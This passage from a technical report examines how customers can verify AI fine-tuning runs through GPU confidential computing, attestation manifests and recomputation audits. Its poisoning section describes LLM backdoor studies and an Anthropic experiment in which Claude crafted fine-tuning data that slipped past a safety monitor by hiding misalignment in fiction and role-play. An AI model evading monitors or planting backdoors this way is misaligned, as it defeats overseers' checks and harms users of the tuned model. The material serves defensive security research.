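| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory | Most commands, queues and completion signals | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
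| Erasing of GPU memory | Commands, against alteration | The commands are readable, and the host can change the completion signals |
| CUDA operations | Unknown in detail | Unknown in detail |

Most of these weaknesses reveal activity, which matters little to whether a run was honest. The one in the first row is more relevant because a host that changes the metadata might reorder, repeat or drop commands, even though it can't read or rewrite their contents. The researchers call this a possible partial loss of integrity. The affected commands handle tasks such as setting up the GPU and managing its resources, so dropping one isn't the same as skipping a training step. The researchers didn't demonstrate an altered computation. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

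In the fourth row, a host might redirect the GPU to the host's own commands, but the GPU checks a signature before running commands and should reject these. In the fifth, a false completion signal might cause the driver to treat some memory as erased when the GPU hadn't erased it, which would mainly threaten the secrecy of the customer's data.

The last row matters most to a fine-tuning customer, because CUDA handles the examples, the weights, the kernels and the kernels' arguments. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the keys for encrypted transfers, but they couldn't follow what it did with every kind of data. They call their account of this path reasoned speculation about what the design requires.

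Later measurements fill part of the gap. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to a virtual machine and recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. This is strong evidence that bulk data leaves the GPU encrypted, but the test doesn't cover smaller items, such as the arguments that specify which data a kernel uses.

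The IBM and Ohio State analysis also tested a narrow range of hardware. Its server had eight H100s, but the software of the time allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine in this mode, so it tested one. The paper discusses links between GPUs but doesn't test them, and its experiments don't cover Blackwell.

### Memory and links in Hopper and Blackwell

Many training jobs need several GPUs that constantly exchange data. In NVIDIA's large servers, this data travels over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection, usually through switch chips. Hopper and Blackwell differ most in how they protect this traffic.

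| | Hopper, single-GPU mode | Hopper, eight-GPU mode | Blackwell B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per virtual machine | 1 | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | None | Not encrypted | Encrypted by dedicated hardware |
| GPU memory | Closed to the host | Closed to the host | Closed to the host |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to one virtual machine. NVIDIA announced that attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, and that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Gradients in a Hopper training job therefore travel between GPUs unencrypted and without the authentication tags that would reveal a change.

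A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to record and decode its signals may be hard to get. That offers little protection if the service operator owns the servers and has plenty of time to work on them.

Blackwell has hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine. A user later reported that servers with eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590, in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* By July 2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes the next-generation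 Vera Rubin NVL72 as a rack that forms one protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the data in it as encrypted, but Gu and colleagues point out that a GPU needs its code and data unencrypted in its own memory. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory is external to the GPU. On the H100, the memory chips share a package with the GPU, and the protection comes from the firewall and from the difficulty of opening the package without destroying it. NVIDIA says the mode is not meant to withstand such sophisticated physical attacks.

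Long jobs on Hopper could also run out of the unique numbers used for encryption, because the eight-GPU mode can't replace its encryption keys during a session. NVIDIA warns in its notes that transfers will fail if this happens. The remedy is to restart the virtual machine. A training run would then have to resume from saved weights, and the customer would need evidence that they were the latest ones.

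### Slowdown on a single server

Encryption adds work wherever data leaves a chip. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this overhead in data-parallel training, the most common way of using several GPUs. Each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their gradients so that every copy makes the same update.

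They usually do this by passing pieces of the gradient around a ring. With $n$ GPUs, each exchange takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts one outgoing piece and decrypts one incoming piece. If a training step involves $k$ exchanges, each GPU performs this many cryptographic operations:

$$C = 4k(n-1)$$

ResNet-50, a small image model, needs 5 exchanges per step, which takes 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 exchanges and 1,704 operations. Without encryption, the GPUs can do most of this communication while they compute. Lee and colleagues found that with encryption, the GPUs could no longer do this. Across six models on four GPUs, the average training step took 8.68 times as long with encryption, and a GPT-2-XL step took 41.6 times as long. On eight GPUs, a GPT-2-XL step took 81.8 times as long.

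Raising the size limit on each exchange cut the number of transfers for GPT-2-XL from 145 to 9 in the best setting. The slowdown fell to 3.03 times on four GPUs and was 1.62 times on two. A different method, which splits the model's weights among the GPUs instead of copying them, slowed a two-GPU job by only 21%.

These numbers come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for encrypted training across several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption software. They validated it against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the training times differed by 16% and 13% for the two image models and by an average of 1.3% for the language models. But that test used one GPU, so it did not validate the emulated gradient exchange between GPUs, which caused nearly all the slowdown. The study also trained GPT-2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation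 to overlap with the communication.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of confidential computing on a server with eight B200s and an Intel processor with TDX. They ran each job twice from the same disk, once with confidential computing and once without. They trained two of their own models. The first was dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every piece of text. The second was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them.

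| Source | Job | Time per step without and with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, four GPUs, emulated encryption | – | 41.6× |
| Lee and colleagues | The same, with larger exchanges | – | 3.03× |
| Asad and Grunseid | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 s and 15.8 s | 1.13× |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, FP8 | 14.5 s and 18.0 s | 1.24× |
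| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s and 2.40 s | 1.11× |

The bf16 and FP8 number formats use 16 and 8 bits. The authors report a 10 to 13% overhead for confidential training in bf16 and attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Computation within each GPU ran at normal speed.

The paper attributes the worse FP8 result to traffic taking up more of each step, since the smaller format speeds up computation but leaves the same amount of traffic to encrypt. This explanation fits the paper's measurements poorly, because FP8 steps took longer than bf16 steps even without protection. Whatever the reason, bf16 was the better choice on this server.

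Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits if the overhead looks small. Their method is still fair, since each comparison changes only the protection, and the paper reports unfavourable results too. They assume the protection is secure rather than testing it, and their overhead measurements exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

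The results differ so widely, 13% against a factor of 41.6, mostly because the two studies measured different things. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated hardware, whereas the emulation used the GPU's general-purpose computing units. The studies also used different models and divided the work differently. Still, the B200 results support Lee and colleagues' finding that encryption slows small messages most. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. For the bulk operation that combines gradients, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The B200 paper reports this as a 10% drop, but its figures give about 16%.

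A 13% slowdown would add about 8 seconds to the 62.8-second job from the start of the report. A factor of 3.03 would bring the job to a little over 3 minutes, and a factor of 41.6 to about 44 minutes. These are only illustrations, because the hardware and models differ. An 8-billion-parameter model may not need several GPUs, especially if the customer wants only an adapter, and with a single GPU there would be no traffic between GPUs to encrypt.

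Neither study gives a clear figure for how much protection slows training on a single GPU, but Asad and Grunseid's other measurements suggest where the slowdown would arise. Each command that the processor sends to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection, so a thousand commands would add 12 milliseconds to a step of roughly half a second. The slowdown would be greater for software that waits for each command before sending the next. In their tests of inference on one GPU, the slowdown ranged from under 1% to 39%, depending mainly on the software.

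Loading the model is a smaller concern. Encrypted transfers to the GPU reached about 10 gigabytes per second in one test. At that rate the 16 gigabytes of weights would take 1.6 seconds to load, and the job loads them only once. An audit that copied all the weights out after every step would need 128 such transfers, which would take several times as long as the training.

Confidential mode also disables some tools engineers use to speed up training. Detailed profiling of GPU code and CUDA's usual timers don't work, because their measurements could leak information about protected data. An operator would have to tune its software with the mode off, then check that it behaves the same with the mode on. Training on the CPU alone would avoid the GPU's complications, but it is far slower.

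### Training across several servers

Jobs that need more than eight GPUs have to run on more than one server. Normally, a network card can read gradients straight from a GPU's memory and send them to another server, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. The network card is outside the protected boundary, so letting it read GPU memory directly would expose protected data.

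The gradients have to take a longer route to the second server. The GPU encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer. The virtual machine decrypts them, then encrypts them again before sending them over the network, and the second server repeats the process in reverse. Asad and Grunseid found that the link between processor and GPU handles this extra traffic poorly. Only about one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, so adding threads doesn't help. In their tests, the encrypted link ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 for an unprotected transfer to the GPU.

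An 8-billion-parameter model produces about 16 gigabytes of gradients per step, at two bytes per parameter. One GPU would need at least 1.6 seconds to send them to its host CPU, about three times as long as a whole step in the running example. Eight GPUs could share the work, and adapter training has far fewer gradients to send, so the problem would be worst for full training of large models. None of these studies measured it. Asad and Grunseid used a single server, and Lee and colleagues only predict that encryption on the CPU would become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

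The evidence also grows more complicated, because every server has its own confidential virtual machine and CPU report, plus up to eight GPUs with their own reports. The virtual machines have to verify one another before they exchange gradients, because a single unverified machine in the job could send false gradients that every other machine would add to its own.

A proposed remedy is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device to its protected boundary after checking the device's identity and measurements. The device could then read and write the virtual machine's protected memory directly, without bounce buffers, while a companion standard encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Gu and colleagues expect this to improve security as well as speed, because programmers would no longer have to decide piece by piece which data to encrypt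 and risk missing some.

Direct transfers between servers could resume inside the protected boundary if the GPU, the network card, the processor and any PCIe switch in between all supported TDISP. The GPU's evidence would still cover only the device and its firmware, so the customer would need the CPU report to identify the training program.

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper lists TDISP as an option for Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another. Gu and colleagues report that with driver version 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still relied entirely on bounce buffers. Linux kernel 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for encrypting PCIe links and authenticating devices, with more planned for later versions. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the kind of B200 server they tested.

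## The gap between attesting code and attesting data

The CPU report can identify the training program, but developers usually write such programs to work with any dataset. Suppose the measured image for the 128-step job reads its 2,048 examples from a file called train.jsonl. An honest operator supplies the customer's file, while a dishonest one replaces 50 of the examples with its own and saves the result under the same name. The file arrives after launch, so neither the launch measurement nor the GPU's report covers it. Both runs load the same code, complete 128 steps and produce valid reports with identical measurements, even though the data claim is true only for the honest run.

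The base model has the same gap, because its 16 gigabytes of weights also come from disk after launch. An operator could close both gaps by building the data and the model into the image. Each job would then have its own launch measurement, and the customer would have to rebuild an image of more than 16 gigabytes to calculate the reference value. Published designs instead leave the image unchanged and have the measured code record what it reads.

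### How measured code records its inputs

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built such a system for small models in an Intel TEE. When training ends, their program outputs a signed record with hashes of the finished model, its architecture, the dataset and the training configuration. Fine-tuning also starts from a base model, so a training manifest for the running example would contain five hashes:

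$$m = \big(h(C),\; h(\theta_0),\; h(D),\; h(\eta),\; h(\theta_{128})\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m)$$

$C$ is the training code, $D$ the dataset, $\eta$ the settings, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{128}$ the weights before and after training. The private key $k$ is the one that the virtual machine generates after launch and ties to the attestation report through the free field. A customer can then reason from the hardware to the data:

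1. The report shows that a genuine processor loaded the agreed image.
2. The free field connects that image to the public key, and the customer trusts the image's code to keep $k$ secret.
3. The signature $\sigma$ therefore shows that the agreed code issued the manifest.
4. The customer trusts that code to hash the files it really uses, so a matching hash shows that the run used the agreed file.

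Duddu and colleagues leave out the separate key and put a hash of the record directly into the report. A separate key is more convenient for a busy service because one report can cover many manifests, but anyone who steals the key can sign false manifests. A service on Intel hardware could also record the dataset's hash in a runtime register.

The code must hash the same bytes that it trains on. If it hashes a file on disk and then reopens it for training, the host can swap the file in between, because the host controls the disk. Duddu and colleagues avoid this by hashing each file while reading it into protected memory. The 2,048 examples would probably take only a few megabytes, so the code could keep them all in protected memory for the whole run.

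### The Oasis fine-tuning experiment

Oasis Labs' *Verifiable AI* describes a small job that put these pieces together. The company, which develops privacy technology for the Oasis blockchain, used a server with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an NVIDIA H100. It trained an adapter for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to teach the model a fact from after its knowledge cutoff. The job had seven steps:

1. The confidential virtual machine started from a chosen firmware, kernel and initial file system, which the launch measurement covered along with the launch configuration.
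2. A script in the initial file system hashed two disk images and compared them with hashes in the kernel command line. One image contained a standard operating system and the other, called the seed image, contained the configuration for this application.
3. A script from the seed image installed NVIDIA's attestation software and verified the GPU.
4. Another script from the seed image received the training job's code, checked it against a hash and ran it.
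5. The job generated a key pair and obtained an attestation report containing the key's fingerprint.
6. A Python program fine-tuned the model.
7. The job wrote a manifest with information about the adapter, the base model and the training data, and signed it with the private key.

A separate program then checked the evidence. It followed the certificate chain to AMD's root key, examined the report's fields about trusted software, and verified the report's signature. It also confirmed that the virtual machine's public key matched the report and that the matching private key had signed the manifest. If every check passed, the program published hashes of the model and the manifest on a blockchain.

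In the first four steps, each stage checks the next before running it. The chain is complete if the hash used in step 4 is stored in the seed image. Otherwise, the operator could supply a different job with a matching hash. The report in step 5 predates the training, so it can't show that training took place. That evidence comes from the manifest, but a job program that wrote a false dataset hash would still produce a valid signature.

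Oasis Labs does not specify which fields its checker examines for trusted software, so a customer would have to make sure that it compares the launch measurement with a reference value. Without that comparison, an operator could start a different image on a genuine AMD processor, let it create its own key, and sign any manifest. The blockchain makes a manifest hard to change after publication but does not ensure that it was true when published. The checker also does not compare any dataset hash with a file held outside the service, so the customer has to do that.

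The job took an average of 30 seconds over five runs, compared with 12 seconds directly on the host. Oasis Labs warns that such a small test may not be representative, and it does not break down the extra 18 seconds. If most of that was fixed overhead, it would matter little in a longer job. The 10 to 13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured for much larger bf16 jobs on newer GPUs is a better guide to long runs.

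The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are also working on credible records of how a model was trained, according to *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware that could verify how developers use AI chips.

### Preprocessing, order, seeds and added data

A service rarely feeds an uploaded file to the model unchanged. It may put each example into a chat format, convert the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments that a language model processes), shorten long examples and remove faulty ones. Each step can change what the model learns. If the settings cut every example off at 512 tokens, the model is not trained on the rest of longer ones, even though the hash of the uploaded file is correct.

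Bicakci's proposed grant-evaluation system records one hash of the original document and another of the cleaned text given to the model. A fine-tuning manifest could do the same for the uploaded file and the tokenized examples. But Bicakci's system cleans the documents outside the TEE, so only the operator's log connects the two hashes. A fine-tuning service could avoid this problem by converting the file inside the measured image. The customer could then check the hash of the original file and rely on the measured code for the conversion.

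Datasets too large for protected memory raise a further difficulty. The training program has to fetch examples from ordinary storage in random order, and the host can alter an example at any time before the program reads it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, handle this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. In simplified form, the program starts from zero and adds the hash of each example as it reads it:

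$$\mathcal{H}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) \bmod N$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th example the program reads and $N$ is a very large number. If the program reads every example once, in any order, the total matches the expected value. A missing, repeated or altered example changes the total. Because the program hashes each example at the moment of use, the host gains nothing by tampering with the disk afterwards.

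This kind of hash can't show the order in which training used the examples, which matters because each update starts from the weights the previous one left. The manifest must therefore include the random seed, and the measured code must derive the order from it. A service that chose the seed itself could try many and keep the one it preferred, so the customer should supply the seed, or both parties should agree on a public source of random numbers.

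Services may also mix in their own examples, for instance to keep the model from losing general skills. A manifest that lists only the customer's file, with the correct hash, would then be accurate but incomplete. The measured code has to list every file it reads and refuse all others. Gramine, the software that Duddu and colleagues use to run Python in an Intel TEE, blocks any file missing from its configuration. It checks "trusted" files against a hash but lets the program read "allowed" files without any check. An operator could list its extra examples as "allowed", so the verifier has to read the configuration as well as the training code.

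A customer can check the data with little work by hashing the file before uploading it, keeping an exact copy, and comparing the hash with the one in the manifest. The bytes must be identical, so an upload page that changes the line endings or reformats the file will cause a mismatch even if the service is honest. A mismatch also doesn't show which example changed, so a service could make disputes easier to settle by listing a separate hash for each example. It should add a secret random value to each example before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short example and confirm the guess by hashing it.

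### From the trained weights to the served model

A customer who downloads the weights can hash them and compare the result with the manifest. If they match, the delivery claim is true. A customer who can only send prompts to an endpoint has no file to hash and needs evidence from the machine that processes the prompts.

Duddu and colleagues designed a separate attestation for this. A measured inference program signs hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer:

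$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(h(\theta),\; h(\text{prompt}),\; h(\text{answer})\big)$$

If $h(\theta)$ equals the hash of $\theta_{128}$ in the training manifest, the tuned model produced the answer. In the paper's tests, requesting a new hardware report for every answer took 23 to 32 milliseconds, and the whole procedure added between 40% and almost 4,000% to the time for one inference. The largest figure came from a tiny model whose inference took less than a millisecond. Signing with a key that the hardware had attested once took much less time. The paper gives the remaining overhead as 0.17 to 1.17%, but its reported times imply 17 to 117%.

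Much of that overhead came from hashing the model again for every answer. These tests imply a hashing speed of roughly 600 megabytes per second, so hashing 16 gigabytes would take about 26 seconds, too long for a chat service to spend on each reply. A practical server would hash the weights once while loading them and keep them in protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues also define an attestation for a whole chat session, so one report can cover many replies.

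The link between training and serving can break in several places:

- The endpoint runs on ordinary servers, so the customer has evidence about the training but none about the answers. The Oasis experiment stops at a published hash of the trained model and leaves attested inference for later.
- The endpoint runs in a TEE, but its program loads weights from disk without hashing them. The report then covers the serving code and not the model, which is the same gap that altered training data exploits.
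- The service changes the weights after training. It might merge the adapter into the base model or quantize the result, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Either change gives a new hash that doesn't appear in the manifest.
- The service sends only some prompts to the attested server. A report from that server is valid, but it says nothing about replies from other machines.

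Solving the third problem requires another signed record. Chantasantitam and colleagues treat quantization as a separate operation to attest, with one hash for the input model and another for the output model. The customer can then follow the hashes from the training manifest to the served model. To deal with diverted prompts, the customer needs either a signature on every answer or an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested virtual machine. In the system that Jin and colleagues propose, the provider instead sends hashes to the client during both fine-tuning and inference, and a CPU TEE later recomputes parts of the work to check them.

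### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe its contents. The customer's 2,048 examples could contain wrong answers, text copied without permission or a planted backdoor, and the manifest would still be valid. Bicakci makes a similar point about grant evaluation, where attestation can show that the declared model processed the unmodified application but not that it made a good decision.

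How much a matching hash tells the customer depends mostly on who else holds the file.

| File | What the customer can compare the hash with | What a match shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own examples | The file it uploaded | The run used this exact file | Mistakes or poison already in the file |
| A public dataset or open-weight model | A copy from the publisher | Which release the run used | Quality, rights, hidden defects |
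| Examples licensed from another company | A hash from that company, if it provides one | The run used what the company supplied | Where the company got the data, and its quality |
| The service's private examples | Hashes in earlier manifests | The file has not changed between jobs | Almost everything about the contents |
| A proprietary base model | Hashes in earlier manifests | It is the same model as before | How the service trained it and what it can do |

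In the first row, the customer collected the examples, can read them and should know where they came from. The remaining concern is whether the service used them unchanged. A matching hash can confirm this, so it covers most of what the customer wants to know.

The customer sees only a 32-byte hash of the service's private examples and has no copy of them to check it against. This commitment still has some value, because if the model later behaves badly, the service can't give investigators a cleaner dataset and pass it off as the original. An auditor who has inspected the file can also publish its hash, and customers can look for that hash in their manifests.

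A commitment to a proprietary base model has the same limits. It can show that two jobs started from identical weights, or that the service tuned the same model an auditor tested earlier, but not whether those weights contain a backdoor or are the model named in the service's price list. A customer who chooses an open-weight model can check its identity by downloading it and calculating the hash independently.

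### Poisoned data with a correct hash

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a training set. If those examples are already in the file when the customer hashes it, every check on the manifest will pass. Three recent studies suggest that a customer can't easily rule out poisoning by checking how much of the data is bad, running the examples through a screening program, or testing each part of the dataset separately.

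Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoned documents have less effect in a larger dataset. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

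The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data meant to make it obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as one tuned without poison. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team tuned through OpenAI's commercial service.

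The figure of 250 comes from training from scratch, so it doesn't show how many of the customer's 2,048 examples would have to be bad. The backdoors were also simple, and further clean training weakened some of them. But a customer who buys examples from contractors can't assume a few bad ones will be harmless in a large file. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route for such an attack, though they note nobody has closely studied how practical it would be.

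Screening the examples before training is an obvious defence. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested one such screen at Anthropic, a monitor like those the company uses in production. Claude had to write fine-tuning examples that would get past the monitor and leave a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue or endorse harmful aims. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

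The contest deliberately favoured the attacker, who could practise against the monitor. An attacker without that access would have a harder time, and the monitor is only one of several defences at Anthropic. But publishing a screening program's source code, the usual way to let customers trust a measured program, would give attackers the same chance to practise. A service could keep the program secret and have an auditor vouch for its hash, but customers would then depend on the auditor.

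The third study, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when a service combines datasets. The researchers fine-tuned small open-weight models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone, then repeated the training with clean examples added. In one experiment, the poisoned data was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but each prompt included a particular name. A model tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from prompts without that name, the tuned model answered in German in 72.0% of tests that mentioned the name and in none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

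A second experiment, with 970 training examples, is closer to the job in the running example. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test it was supposed to pass, under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before any tuning. Replacing 80% of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a customer who tested only ordinary prompts would probably have missed the change.

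Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps the model work out what the unwanted behaviour goes with. In the poisoned set, the trigger and the task always appear together, and the model tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out that explanation. A simple regression model in the paper expresses how much of the behaviour the tuned model picks up:

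$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the paper's constants ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. These constants were chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the formula explains the pattern but is not further evidence for it. Under the formula, no check on the poisoned file alone could predict the outcome, because $L$ also depends on $n_c$ and $q$, which are properties of the other data.

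The study covers only small models and poison that the researchers made themselves. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none. The results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, whose poison already worked without much clean data. For a fine-tuning customer, the practical risk is in the examples a service mixes in. Two files could each pass a safety test and still produce a backdoor together, so any test has to cover the full mixture in the proportions the service used.

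### Attesting properties of data and models

A TEE can also run a program that calculates a property $P$ of a dataset file $D$, such as the ratio of women to men in the records, and signs $P$ together with $h(D)$. Duddu and colleagues call this property attestation. If the same $h(D)$ appears in a training manifest, the customer knows, without seeing the data, that the model was trained on data with that property.

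This is most useful for the service's private examples. Suppose the service adds 5,000 of them to the customer's 2,048. The two sides could agree on a program that counts the examples, looks for copies of the customer's test questions and scores each example for harmful content. The program would run inside a TEE on the full mixture, and the customer would receive the results and the hash. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which relies on cryptographic proofs instead, describes such hardware-backed statements as a complement for cases where proofs require too much computation or are incomplete.

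Checking a property adds little to the running time. In the *Laminator* tests, measuring and attesting a dataset's make-up added 0.36 to 2.05%, and attesting a training run added at most 0.32%. The training figure is small partly because training on a CPU is slow. One text model with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train, so the fraction of a second spent on hashing and signing was a negligible share of the total.

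Chantasantitam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended the method to language models on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Their system can attest preprocessing, fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation, and includes the GPU's attestation in the evidence. They report an overhead below 11% for common operations. Their stated goal was low overhead relative to the same work already running under confidential computing, so a customer should also expect overhead from confidential computing itself. They checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving security properties of protocols, assuming that the hardware works as described and that nobody attacks it physically.

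Such a program can establish that a particular calculation on a particular file gave a particular result. Some properties are results of this kind, such as the number of examples, exact duplicates, the share of text in each language as judged by a named classifier, or a model's score on a fixed test. Others depend on facts outside the file. If somebody entered the wrong sex for half the people in a dataset, the program would sign a wrong sex ratio, even though it had calculated correctly from the data. A program can search for a licence notice, but it can't determine whether the person who added the notice owned the text. Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but doesn't guarantee that its code does what people think. They give the example of a privacy-preserving training method whose implementation might contain a bug.

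Certificates from outside parties can supplement attestations for facts that no program can compute. The publisher of a dataset might sign a statement of where the data came from, and the customer would match the hash in that statement with the hash in the manifest. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this idea to the whole life of a model. Each stage, from data preparation to deployment, produces a signed record that includes hashes of the records behind its inputs. The records go into a public log, where the operator can add entries but can't remove them. A verifier can follow the hashes from the deployed model back to the original data.

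The three researchers work at Intel, whose TDX hardware the prototype uses. They tested it by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, a language model from 2018. Training overhead stayed below 8%, although they call the performance tests preliminary. The prototype did not attest GPUs, which the researchers leave to future confidential GPU technology. An operator therefore could not use it unchanged to attest a modern fine-tuning run.

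Attestation also can't verify what happened to the data before the first attested stage. Spoczynski and colleagues include data producers who misstate their sources among the threats they consider, and their records can reveal that somebody altered or left out a file between two attested stages. But if a contractor collected the examples before the first attested stage, the first record contains only the contractor's signed claim about them. If that claim turns out to be false, the customer at least knows who made it.

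## Auditing a run afterwards by recomputing parts of it

A fully attested run needs GPUs with a confidential mode, which many GPUs in use lack. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) lists the V100, A100 and RTX 4090 as NVIDIA models without any TEE. An operator with such hardware can train normally, keep a record of the run, and let the customer recheck parts of that record inside a CPU TEE. The operator can't alter the check there, and the customer doesn't need to see the weights.

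A customer can audit a training run by repeating some of its steps, because anyone who has the weights before a step, the batch and the settings can compute the weights after it. The operator has to commit to its intermediate results before it learns which ones the customer will check, so any result it fakes might be caught.

### How AFTUNE divides a run into blocks

Jin and colleagues built a system of this kind, called AFTUNE. The TEE on their test machine had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a complete training step of an 8-billion-parameter model, so AFTUNE checks smaller pieces. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a group of neighbouring layers over a group of consecutive steps. With groups of 4 layers and 8 steps, the 128-step job has 16 groups of steps and, judging by the detection rates in the paper, about 136 blocks.

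An audit goes as follows:

1. Before any contract, the operator publishes a hash of the base model. The customer hashes its own data.
2. During training, the operator saves what crosses the edges of each block: the activations (intermediate results that one layer passes to the next), the gradients that travel back the other way, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each group of steps. It sends the hashes to the customer.
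3. After training, the customer picks the blocks to check.
4. A CPU TEE loads the saved values for a chosen block and confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculations and compares the results with the recorded ones.
5. The customer learns only whether the block passed.

The operator computes the hashes itself, so a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the saved values since it hashed them. Recomputing a block shows whether its results are right only if its starting values were correct. Those starting values came from neighbouring blocks, which depend on their own neighbours, back to the published base model and the customer's data. If the customer doesn't recompute a block with false results, its neighbours can still pass, because they were computed correctly from those results.

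Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training has finished to check the run. If the customer starts checking during training, the operator can see when the TEE is busy, and may learn how often the customer checks and which positions it prefers.

AFTUNE can audit the endpoint in the same way, treating each request as a single step without the backward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, this made answers 4 to 14% slower and used up to 3.75 megabytes of storage per request. Checking one block of a request took 6 to 13 seconds.

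### What recording and checking cost

The following measurements are for 2,048 examples in batches of 16, the same size as the running example.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Training time | Slowdown | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No recording | 114.9 s | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 146.6 s | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 134.9 s | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
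| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 128.1 s | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No recording | 62.8 s | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 85.7 s | 36% | 201.0 GB | 21.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 76.1 s | 21% | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 74.0 s | 18% | 131.3 GB | 76.2 s |

Larger blocks mean fewer edges, so the operator has less to hash and store, but each check takes longer. Hashing causes most of the slowdown, even though AFTUNE cuts the data into chunks and hashes them in parallel on the GPU.

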